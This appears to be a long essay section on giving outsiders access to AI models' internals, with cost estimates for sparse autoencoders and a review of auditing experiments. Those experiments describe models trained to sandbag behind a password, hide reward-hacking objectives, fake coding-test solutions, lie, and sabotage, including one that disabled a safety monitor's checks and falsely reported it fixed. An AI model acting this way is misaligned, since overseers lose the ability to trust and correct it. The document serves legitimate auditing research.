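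These contributions are useful, and companies don't have to make them. The main criticism is that the company chooses what to give. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei acknowledging this about Anthropic's own safety reports. They run to hundreds of pages, he writes, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The circuit-tracing library is similarly limited because Anthropic released the method but not the access needed to use it on Claude.

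Embedded evaluators are a better answer to that criticism. In Global Security Mag, Darin Fredde of Ridge Security compares the arrangement to letting a reviewer see how someone did their homework as well as the answers. Jacob Krell doubted that six people could audit a frontier lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. His objection is a fair argument for relying on company employees, who are far more numerous, but Anthropic could also meet it by letting in more outsiders.

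The evaluators do have one advantage over employees. Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Employees of AI companies typically get part of their pay in shares, so most wouldn't qualify, however honest they are.

### Universities and government institutes

Governments already do some sensitive work with AI companies. Anthropic has given the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ongoing access to test its systems. Anthropic says governments bring expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and that their feedback has helped it improve its defences against misuse. The company therefore accepts that government employees can handle some of its most sensitive information and that they know things its own staff don't.

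To do interpretability research, these institutes would need access to models' activations and staff who know how to analyse them. A government institute would be a sensible place to keep findings that could help attackers, because its staff can hold security clearances and it has no model to sell. It would be less suitable for findings that make models more capable, because a government that wants its country to win the AI race might pass them to favoured companies or its own military.

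Academics and students build their careers on publications, and a university department full of visitors is a poor place to guard a frontier model's weights. But universities already run a few institutions designed for secrecy, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which does classified research for the US military on a separate site with its own staff. A laboratory like that could study closed models on secure machines, publish its methods and hold back the details that companies or governments have good reason to protect. Its researchers would have to accept that some of their best work might never appear under their names, as Anthropic's researchers presumably do already.

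## Is compute or access to the weights the main barrier?

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Google's first collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), gave two reasons why outsiders had trouble working with SAEs. The high cost of training a full set limited research outside industry. Companies had also trained some of the best-known large SAEs on proprietary models, so other researchers couldn't easily build on them.

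A government can fix a shortage of computing power by paying for more, but money won't help anyone study a closed model if the developer refuses access to the weights. Which obstacle matters more depends partly on the cost of the computing, which a few multiplications can estimate reasonably well.

### What one layer costs

To train an SAE, researchers first have to harvest activations, which means running the model on a lot of text and saving the numbers. The work involved is about

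operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. The 2 is there because, for each token, the computer multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total. Only active parameters count, because many large models now use just part of themselves on any given token. Kimi K2 Thinking, the open model that Goodfire studied, has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion per token. Goodfire harvested one layer for 3 billion tokens, so the model performed roughly

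2 × 32 billion × 3 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

The formula leaves out the extra work of comparing tokens with one another, which matters mainly for long texts.

Goodfire used ten servers with eight GPUs each for six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. Each GPU therefore averaged about 110 trillion operations a second, around a ninth of the top speed of an NVIDIA H100. That isn't unusual for such a big model, because the GPUs spend much of their time moving data. Goodfire saved time by using existing text, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to write new text one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, generating the same number of tokens would have taken 347 days.

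GPU rental prices vary between suppliers and from month to month, so the estimates in this section assume a round $3 per GPU-hour for a chip like the H100. At that price, the harvest cost $1,440. Even at $10 an hour, it would have cost only $4,800.

Goodfire's activations took up 33 terabytes after compression. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. That may be true for a company with its own hard drives, but a group that rents cloud storage at about $20 per terabyte per month would pay $660 a month to store Goodfire's activations, nearly half of what it cost to collect them.

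Training the SAE is a separate job:

operations ≈ 12 × width × latents × tokens

The width is the number of activations each token has at that layer. An SAE has two tables of weights, one for the encoder and one for the decoder, each with width × latents entries. With two operations per weight, running the SAE on one token takes 4 × width × latents operations. Training also works backwards from the error to find how to adjust each weight. This takes about twice as many operations as running the SAE, or another 8 × width × latents, which brings the total to about 12 × width × latents operations per token.

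Google's figures provide a check on the formula. Lieberum and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on eight Google AI chips, which took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens. If the model was Gemma 2 9B, which has a width of 3,584, the formula gives about 2.3 × 10¹³ operations per batch. That would mean the chips ran at about 52% of their top speed, close to Google's own estimate of 50.8%.

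Kimi K2 has a width of 7,168. Goodfire's post doesn't give the size of its dictionary, so the table below uses three sizes: Google's 131,072 latents, about a million, and the 16 million that OpenAI used for GPT-4. The training estimates are based on each GPU performing 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed.

| Job, for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
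|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest 3 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 480 | $1,440 |
| Train 131,072 latents on them | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 23 | $70 |
| Train about 1 million latents on them | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 188 | $560 |
| Harvest 40 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 6,400 | $19,200 |
| Train about 16 million latents on them | 5.8 × 10²² | 40,100 | $120,000 |

With a small dictionary, nearly all the money goes on running the model. Setting the two formulas equal shows where that changes. The number of tokens cancels out, which leaves

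latents = active parameters / (6 × width)

or about 740,000 for Kimi K2. Above that size, training the SAE takes more operations than running the model does.

Research costs more than one successful run. Google released about five versions of each dictionary, with different numbers of active latents, and a less experienced team would probably have some failures too. But training five dictionaries with a million latents each would still cost only about $2,800. Staff cost far more. Epoch AI reports salaries of $350,000 a year for junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is about $29,000 a month, or 20 times the $1,440 cost of the harvest. Goodfire already had the engineers it needed, and a group without them couldn't have done the job for that amount.

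### Why bigger dictionaries get expensive so quickly

The formula makes the cost look proportional to the number of latents, but larger dictionaries also need more training text. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training an SAE on GPT-4 grew roughly as

tokens ∝ latents^0.65

A dictionary with 16 times as many latents needs about 6 times as many tokens, so training it takes about 97 times as much compute.

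The improvement is much smaller than that. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of a fully trained SAE, measured so that 1 is the error from always guessing the average activations. With n latents, of which k are active on each token, it is

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k × ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 32 active latents and a dictionary of about a million, the error is 0.157 + 0.199, or about 0.36. With 16 million latents it's 0.100 + 0.199, or about 0.30. So roughly 97 times the computation lowers the error by a sixth.

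The 0.199 doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary, so if the formula is right, no SAE of this design with 32 active latents could get below an error of about 0.20, however much anyone spent on it. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining structure may be of a different kind or simply noise. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so costs will keep rising as models grow.

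Templeton and colleagues saw similar diminishing returns on Claude 3 Sonnet, where loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. They reduced the compute needed by working on the activations passed between layers, which have fewer dimensions than each layer has neurons. Even so, much of the compute for their largest dictionary went into latents that never fired on the test sample.

Better software can reduce this computation. The 12 in the formula applies when the computer does the full calculation for every latent, though nearly all of them are zero on any given token. Leo Gao wrote code that skips the zeros. The encoder must still score every latent to find the strongest, which accounts for 2 of the 12, but the other steps need only the active ones. At best, this cuts the computation to a sixth.

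### What a full suite costs

Researchers who want to follow a computation through a model need dictionaries at many layers. The two Google collections show what that involves.

| Project | Size of the dictionaries | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 16 million latents at one layer | 40 billion tokens |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 34 million latents at one layer | Not published |
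| Gemma Scope (2024) | More than 30 million latents in over 400 SAEs | 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE, about 20 pebibytes stored |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | SAEs at every layer of five models | About 110 petabytes stored |

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's width. If it was 12,288, the same as GPT-3's, training that SAE would cost about $200,000 by the full formula at today's assumed price. Gao's code could have brought that down to about $35,000, not counting the cost of running GPT-4.

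Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which announced the first Google collection, puts the computation for it at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of what it took to train GPT-3. Applying the SAE formula to every dictionary in the collection, with five versions of each, gives a similar result of about 6 × 10²² operations, close to a fifth of the roughly 3.1 × 10²³ that OpenAI used for GPT-3. This would cost about $125,000 on rented GPUs.

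That is surprisingly cheap for a project of this size, but storing the data would be a bigger problem. At $20 per terabyte per month, renting storage for 20 pebibytes (about 22,500 terabytes) would cost $450,000 a month, and Gemma Scope 2's 110 petabytes would cost $2.2 million. Lieberum and colleagues advise teams without enough disk space to generate activations as they need them and discard them afterwards. This takes more computation and makes it harder to change the settings and try again.

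Anyone who wanted a full suite for Kimi K2, which has 61 layers, would face the same choice. A single run of the model passes through every layer, so harvesting all of them takes hardly more computation than harvesting the last one. But it produces 61 times as much data, about 2 petabytes for Goodfire's 3 billion tokens, and the servers would have to save it as fast as the model produced it. A team that reran the model for each layer could use much less storage, but would pay up to $88,000 for the harvest instead of $1,440.

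To match Google's approach, a team would train SAEs at three places in each layer, with five versions of each, 131,072 latents and 8 billion tokens. Training would cost about $172,000. Harvesting activations one layer at a time would add up to $234,000, for a total of about $400,000 before salaries, storage and failed runs.

At the rates assumed here, the job would keep NDIF's eight H200 GPUs busy for nearly two years, during which nobody else could use them. A machine with 464 comparable GPUs, the number in Georgia Tech's Nexus, could finish in about 12 days.

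### Finding every concept in every layer

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues judged that they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. They wrote that finding them in every layer with their existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

That sounds odd, since an SAE is far simpler than a language model. Kimi K2 shows how it can happen. Training a language model takes about 6 × active parameters × tokens operations, made up of 2 for running it and 4 for working backwards. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2, trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the total was about

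6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as large as OpenAI's on one layer takes 5.8 × 10²² FLOP, or about 2% of the compute used to train the original model. Training one for each of the 61 layers takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than the original training took. Code that skips multiplications by zero might reduce the total to about 20% of the original training compute.

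But 16 million latents per layer may be far too few. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the larger a dictionary usually has to be to include a latent for it. If Kimi K2 needed ten times as many latents, the scaling law for GPT-4 suggests that the computation required would increase about 45-fold. The complete set would then take around 53 times as much computation as training the model, or about 9 times with the best possible saving. These estimates are rough, because nobody knows how many latents would be enough and Gao and colleagues expect their law for training tokens to stop holding eventually. But they support Anthropic's judgement and suggest that a complete dictionary would take too much computation for AI companies as well as outsiders.

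Dictionaries that connect several layers are more expensive again. In an ordinary SAE, each latent has one direction, which helps rebuild the activations at one place. In the type that Anthropic used to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a latent can contribute to its own layer and every later one, and needs a separate direction for each. A model with L layers therefore needs

L × (L + 1) / 2

sets of directions instead of L. For Kimi K2's 61 layers, that is 1,891 sets instead of 61. With 131,072 latents at each layer, the decoder alone would have about 1.8 trillion weights, more than Kimi K2 itself.

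McDougall and colleagues ran into this problem with Gemma Scope 2. Skipping the zeros made computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of weights still grew with the square of the number of layers. They had to split the decoder across many chips, and they saved time by building the multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones they had already trained. Even then, they trained dictionaries spanning every layer only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, the multi-layer dictionaries covered just four layers. Since even Google stopped there, computing power is clearly a barrier to this kind of research.

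### Does anyone still need a dictionary?

Studying a model's neurons directly would avoid all these training costs. Cammarata argues in an October 2026 essay that researchers can do this, and that they turned to SAEs partly because they misread the field's best-known examples.

A neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, took this as an example of superposition, in which unrelated concepts share a neuron. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Other neurons seem to respond to one thing at first and later to related things as well. One neuron in a language model responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron responded to a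 random mixture.

InceptionV1's last layer had been almost unreadable. When Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its design, on the same data and at about the same size, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This is good evidence about one image model. Cammarata calls the audit of the language model Qwen3-32B preliminary. It found that roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% had jobs that nobody yet understood.

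In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more carefully on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model that vary from token to token. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write a short description of each. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage.

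The 95% comes from an easy test, a comparison with random text. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" would do well on it even if the neuron responded only to the state's ski resorts. Two harder tests are more convincing. In one, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. In the other, a model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues still concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

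Anthropic's fellows instead asked what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist, and in both cases it adds the word "John". Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In their second post, they report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, and help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They did all this safety work on open-weight models, so outsiders can repeat it.

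Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. He also worries about what neurons do in combination, which a perfect description of each one wouldn't reveal. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks.

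Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models. Interpretability researchers seem to have been calmer about the essay than other AI researchers. One person quoted by thezvi joked that OpenAI staff who don't work on interpretability were treating it as the second coming, while those who do, including Leo Gao, said it was fine.

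The number of neurons is a more practical difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons the model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has far more neurons, around 1.33 million, so it needed about 287,000 for each token, about 20 times as many as the smallest. With an SAE at each of its 62 layers and 100 active latents in each, a researcher would have 6,200 latents to read instead, though the SAEs would usually lose more of the model's behaviour.

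So neurons haven't made dictionaries useless. A shorter list is easier to read, and when a team wants an overview of everything a model is doing on a token, an SAE may still be the better tool, for all the disappointing results Google DeepMind got with them. For a narrow question, such as how a model handles verb agreement, neurons now look like the sensible place to start. They are also much cheaper. Running Llama 3.1 8B forwards and backwards on 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens takes about

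6 × 8 billion × 100,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations

or 12 seconds on one GPU at the rate assumed above. A researcher could repeat that 1,000 times, changing the activations each time, in under four hours.

Describing neurons also costs money. Kimi K2 has about 47 million of them, so at one cent each, which is probably optimistic for an AI agent that runs experiments, describing them all would cost about $470,000. That is more than the Google-style suite of SAEs for the same model. But SAE latents need labels too, and researchers can share either kind of label once they have it. Goodfire has already put a browsable atlas of neurons online.

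If Nanda's objection is right, access to the weights becomes more important. Researchers who want to know what neurons do in combination have to keep running new experiments on the model, changing some activations and watching others. A published dictionary or atlas can't replace those experiments.

### Where each barrier applies

Neither compute nor access to the weights is much of a barrier to work on one layer of an open model. Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2, one of the largest open models, and a dictionary of a million latents would together cost about $2,000. The same work on Gemma 2 9B would cost much less. A university group is more likely to lack an engineer who can make the software work, and NDIF can help with that for experiments that don't need billions of tokens.

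Computing power and engineering are the main barriers to building a full suite for a large open model. Few university groups can spend $400,000 on GPU time for one project or store petabytes of data, but a public programme could. The $400,000 is less than a fifth of what NDIF's grant provides in an average year, and well under the $1.5 million cap on projects in AI Forge's first round. The programme would have to pay only once, because anyone could then use the dictionaries. For a dictionary of every concept, however, the barrier is the method, and more money won't help until somebody finds a cheaper one.

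For a closed model, the barrier is access. An outsider who could use all of Nexus still couldn't collect activations from Claude, because Anthropic doesn't sell them. The computing would cost the developer little. If a closed model used ten times as many parameters per token as Kimi K2, and the GPUs ran as efficiently as Goodfire's, collecting activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens would take about 4,800 GPU-hours, or $14,400. The free model access that METR used for its inquiry at OpenAI was worth roughly 28 times as much. The cost of the GPUs is therefore not a good reason for a developer to refuse such a request, though security or trade secrets may be.

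## How much does access to internals improve outside scrutiny?

Giving outsiders access to a closed model's internals has drawbacks, so it matters how much more they would find. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor limited to queries can't do a rigorous audit. They surveyed existing research instead of running experiments, and some of their reasons are much better supported than others.

Some of the reasons are logical. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. An auditor who sees only final outputs also can't tell whether the model is safe or a good filter is blocking its unsafe outputs.

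The best experimental evidence concerns attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. With image models, researchers who have gradients find such inputs far more easily than researchers who search without them. The advantage is smaller for text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. People developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. So gradients are valuable, but outsiders can sometimes use those of another model.

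Research also supports letting auditors train a model and inspect its training data. Several studies found that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a language model's safety training and reveal abilities that don't normally show in its responses. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked.

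The evidence for interpretability is thinner. Casper and colleagues cite cases where it exposed weaknesses, but their main example is hypothetical. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't pander to the user's politics. They concede that the methods are imperfect, and they wrote before Google DeepMind published disappointing results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

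*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors need at least query access to a model, but leaves open when they need more. Researchers have since begun to test this directly.

### Auditing games

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, people looked for a flaw planted in a language model without knowing what it was. Anthropic had trained the model on documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to exploit the quirks and to hide that it was doing so.

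Three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective. The team that could use the model only through an interface did not.

The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. The training documents described the quirks outright, so a team could find the answer by searching them, and Anthropic had trained the game's SAE on the same documents. The result therefore supports giving auditors weights and training data together, but doesn't show how much either would have achieved alone. The comparison also included only one team without this access.

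Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, came closer to isolating the SAE's contribution. They rebuilt the flawed model from Llama 3.3 70B and applied a ready-made SAE that had not been trained on the documents. One latent fired when the model showed any of three quirks: adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging people to vote. But in the original Llama the same latent fired mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so its usual label might well have misled an auditor. They didn't run an auditing game, and they don't know whether the latent would have helped anyone.

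Simple queries also did worse on the rebuilt model. In one technique, the auditor gives the model an unfinished description of an assistant's odd behaviour and lets it continue. This exposed the quirks in 11.4% of attempts on Anthropic's original model but almost never worked on the rebuilt one. A small change in training can therefore affect how much an auditor learns without access to internals.

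In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the original puzzle to AI agents with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These results don't isolate the effect of the interpretability tools either.

### When the auditors had internals and still lost

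In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners gave auditors the harder task of finding models that were sandbagging, or doing worse on tests than they could. A red team prepared five models, including two sandbaggers. One of these, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama that imitated a much weaker Llama unless the prompt contained a password.

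The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running linear probes on activations. They judged one of the five models correctly. They were confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

The probes had correctly indicated deception in Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the result. They had some reason to doubt the probes, which also fired on a harmless model that the red team had trained to overuse double negatives. Access to activations does little to help auditors if they can't tell a real warning from a false one.

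The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on one correct answer restored its full performance, and the auditors raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time. Training also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, so the game isn't a fair test of SAEs.

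The most useful permission was therefore to train the model, which an auditor can do without reading any activations. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its API when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper.

Auditors can do well without internals when a model isn't trying to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. In one, a saboteur was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor. It disabled the monitor's checks and reported that the monitor was fixed.

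Sam Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated summaries and scores had exposed only one of the saboteurs. The other two scored about the same on average as the harmless models, and Bowman caught them by reading the most suspicious conversations. The test was easy, since Anthropic hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, but it shows that careful reading can catch saboteurs that automated summaries and scores miss.

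### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Tests on a handful of models can't show which tools work best. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was further trained not to confess to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

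| What the agent had | Access to internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer from chosen opening words, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked without access to the model's internals. Each makes the model write something other than a normal reply, in response to varied prompts from a second AI model. Without the second model, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

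White-box tools sometimes helped. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on average. Steering for honesty did worst because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

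SAEs added little overall. With them, the agent found a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 using chat alone, but two of the black-box tools helped it do so in 15. In another case, the SAE's latents pointed to competitive programming, but the agent still failed to work out that the model was faking solutions to coding tests. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, so an experienced researcher or a stronger agent might have made better use of the clue.

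No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. If a dangerous model resembled these, giving an auditor access to its internals probably wouldn't be enough with the tools tested here.

Even the successful black-box tools may need the developer's help. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, count writing part of the user's message as black-box access, but note that a standard interface doesn't allow it.

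### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with less access can make up for it with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's level of access to the target model, its number of queries or examples, and its number of parameters.

At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the target's output. The next level added the scores or probabilities behind the output, and further levels added hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times. Where a probe with little access and many queries matched one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries.

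They tried this on three tasks. Two used small artificial classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions from five input numbers. Only the third, detecting lies, used language models.

**Fairness.** If a classifier approves 70% of one group and 40% of another, its fairness gap is 0.30. The probes estimated this gap for classifiers they weren't trained on. With reasonably large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

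This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. Suppose the auditor simply compares approval rates, with m queries per group and a true approval rate of p in both. The standard error of the estimated gap is

√(2p(1 − p) / m)

When p = 0.5 in both groups, the standard error of the difference between their rates is 0.5 with 2 queries per group and 0.1 with 50. Access to the classifier's internals doesn't increase the number of people in the sample.

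**Manipulated answers.** When the auditor asks about one input, a dishonest developer returns the response to another. For example, a bank asked about one loan applicant might report the decision for a similar one. The researchers chose substitute inputs that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes given only the decision scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. Averaged over all the query and probe sizes, adding the score behind the decision raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, bringing it to about 0.69. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and bigger probes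 seldom helped.

Access to internals helped most here because a "yes" is equally plausible for many applicants. The layer nearest the input probably keeps details about the applicant the classifier processed, so it can reveal when that applicant is not the one in the question.

The hidden layers were needed only to detect fairly careful cheating. When the researchers tried substitutes without matching the confidence, the classifier's score alone exposed them almost every time. The researchers also assumed that the developer would hand over the real activations for the substitute. A determined developer could fake those too, although a consistent set of false activations for every layer would be harder to produce than a false "yes".

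### Catching language models in a lie

For the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues used Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The models answered simple questions, such as whether Bishkek is a city, after being told either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. The table gives average AUROC for the largest probes, trained on 3,000 replies.

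| Model | Reply text | Plus word probabilities | Plus one hidden layer | Plus all six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

A probe comparing a lie with an honest reply picked the wrong one about once in 7 tries with the text alone, and about once in 50 with one hidden layer. Adding the other five layers raised the average by only about 0.01.

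More data only partly made up for missing access. On average, probes given access to one of the model's hidden layers and just 100 replies scored 0.924, while probes given 3,000 replies and no hidden layers scored 0.904. Mistral was the only model for which the extra replies helped more than the layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A simple linear classifier did about as well as the best neural probe in almost every case, so limited computing power should not seriously weaken an audit of this kind.

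The researchers then tried the probes, without retraining them, on three other kinds of lies. In one test, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a hazardous multiple-choice question, and the model lied by picking an answer it didn't believe. In another, the user asked only whether the model knew the answer, and the model falsely said it didn't. In the third, the model lied about its own character.

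| Kind of lie | Model | Reply text | All levels of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice | Llama | 0.411 | 0.492 |
| Wrong choice | Mistral | 0.455 | 0.471 |
| Wrong choice | Qwen | 0.530 | 0.743 |
| False denial of knowledge | Llama | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| False denial of knowledge | Mistral | 0.405 | 0.678 |
| False denial of knowledge | Qwen | 0.628 | 0.870 |
| False self-description | Llama | 0.725 | 0.806 |
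| False self-description | Gemma | 0.654 | 0.793 |

Full access scored higher than the text alone in all eight comparisons, but some of the scores are no better than guessing. Even Qwen's 0.870 fell to 0.624 when the researchers kept only replies that denied knowledge, some truthfully and some not. The probe had probably been distinguishing "no" from "yes" more than lies from honest answers.

More access also made some probes worse. On wrong choices, probes using text and word probabilities scored 0.570 on Llama and 0.558 on Mistral, and adding the hidden layers lowered both scores. More training data also lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies for probes using all six layers, from about 0.70 with 300 training replies to 0.67 with 3,000.

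The likely reason is overfitting. The probes were trained on models instructed to deceive, and traces of those instructions may remain in the activations. A probe that detects the instructions will do very well on the same kind of lie and badly on a model that lies without being told to. Eight summary figures about word probabilities leave less room for this mistake than detailed activations do. Llama's score fell least on false self-descriptions, where some models were also instructed to lie, which fits this explanation.

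### Planted flaws and known answers

None of these experiments involved outsiders examining the internals of a closed frontier model. Most used open models, and the saboteurs were specially trained versions of Claude that Anthropic tested itself. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training may leave traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerges naturally. But red teams can make their models unusually hard to catch, as AISI's did, so real audits could have higher or lower success rates than these experiments.

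The experiments by Goyal and colleagues also give only a lower limit on what access can achieve, because they used probes to look for patterns in activations but didn't trace circuits or test the effects of changing activations. In the fairness and manipulation tasks, the classifiers had just 56 hidden neurons, so those results illustrate how access can help but are very weak evidence of how much it would help with a large language model.

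Most importantly, the researchers could train a lie detector because they had thousands of replies already labelled as lies or honest answers. An auditor of a new model could make a similar set by ordering the model to lie, but the probes trained that way did badly on unfamiliar lies.

The best evidence from a frontier model is still Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the auditors worked for Anthropic and were not outsiders. When they suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, they found misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. This may be the most valuable use of internals, but none of the auditing games tested it.

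### What auditors should ask for

Advocates of public infrastructure can point out that researchers did nearly all of this work cheaply on open models. Running the four language models to collect the lie-detection data, including the unfamiliar lies, took about 7 GPU-hours, or about $20 at the rental price assumed earlier. A public programme could test every proposed auditing tool on many planted flaws and many kinds of lies before anybody relied on it, but those tests couldn't show whether Claude has a flaw of its own.

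Advocates of supervised access have good reason to ask for more than queries, but they often don't need full access to the model. Being allowed to fine-tune the model, write unusual prompts and see word probabilities would already help an auditor a lot. For some tasks, activations from a single late layer may provide most of the added benefit of seeing all the activations.

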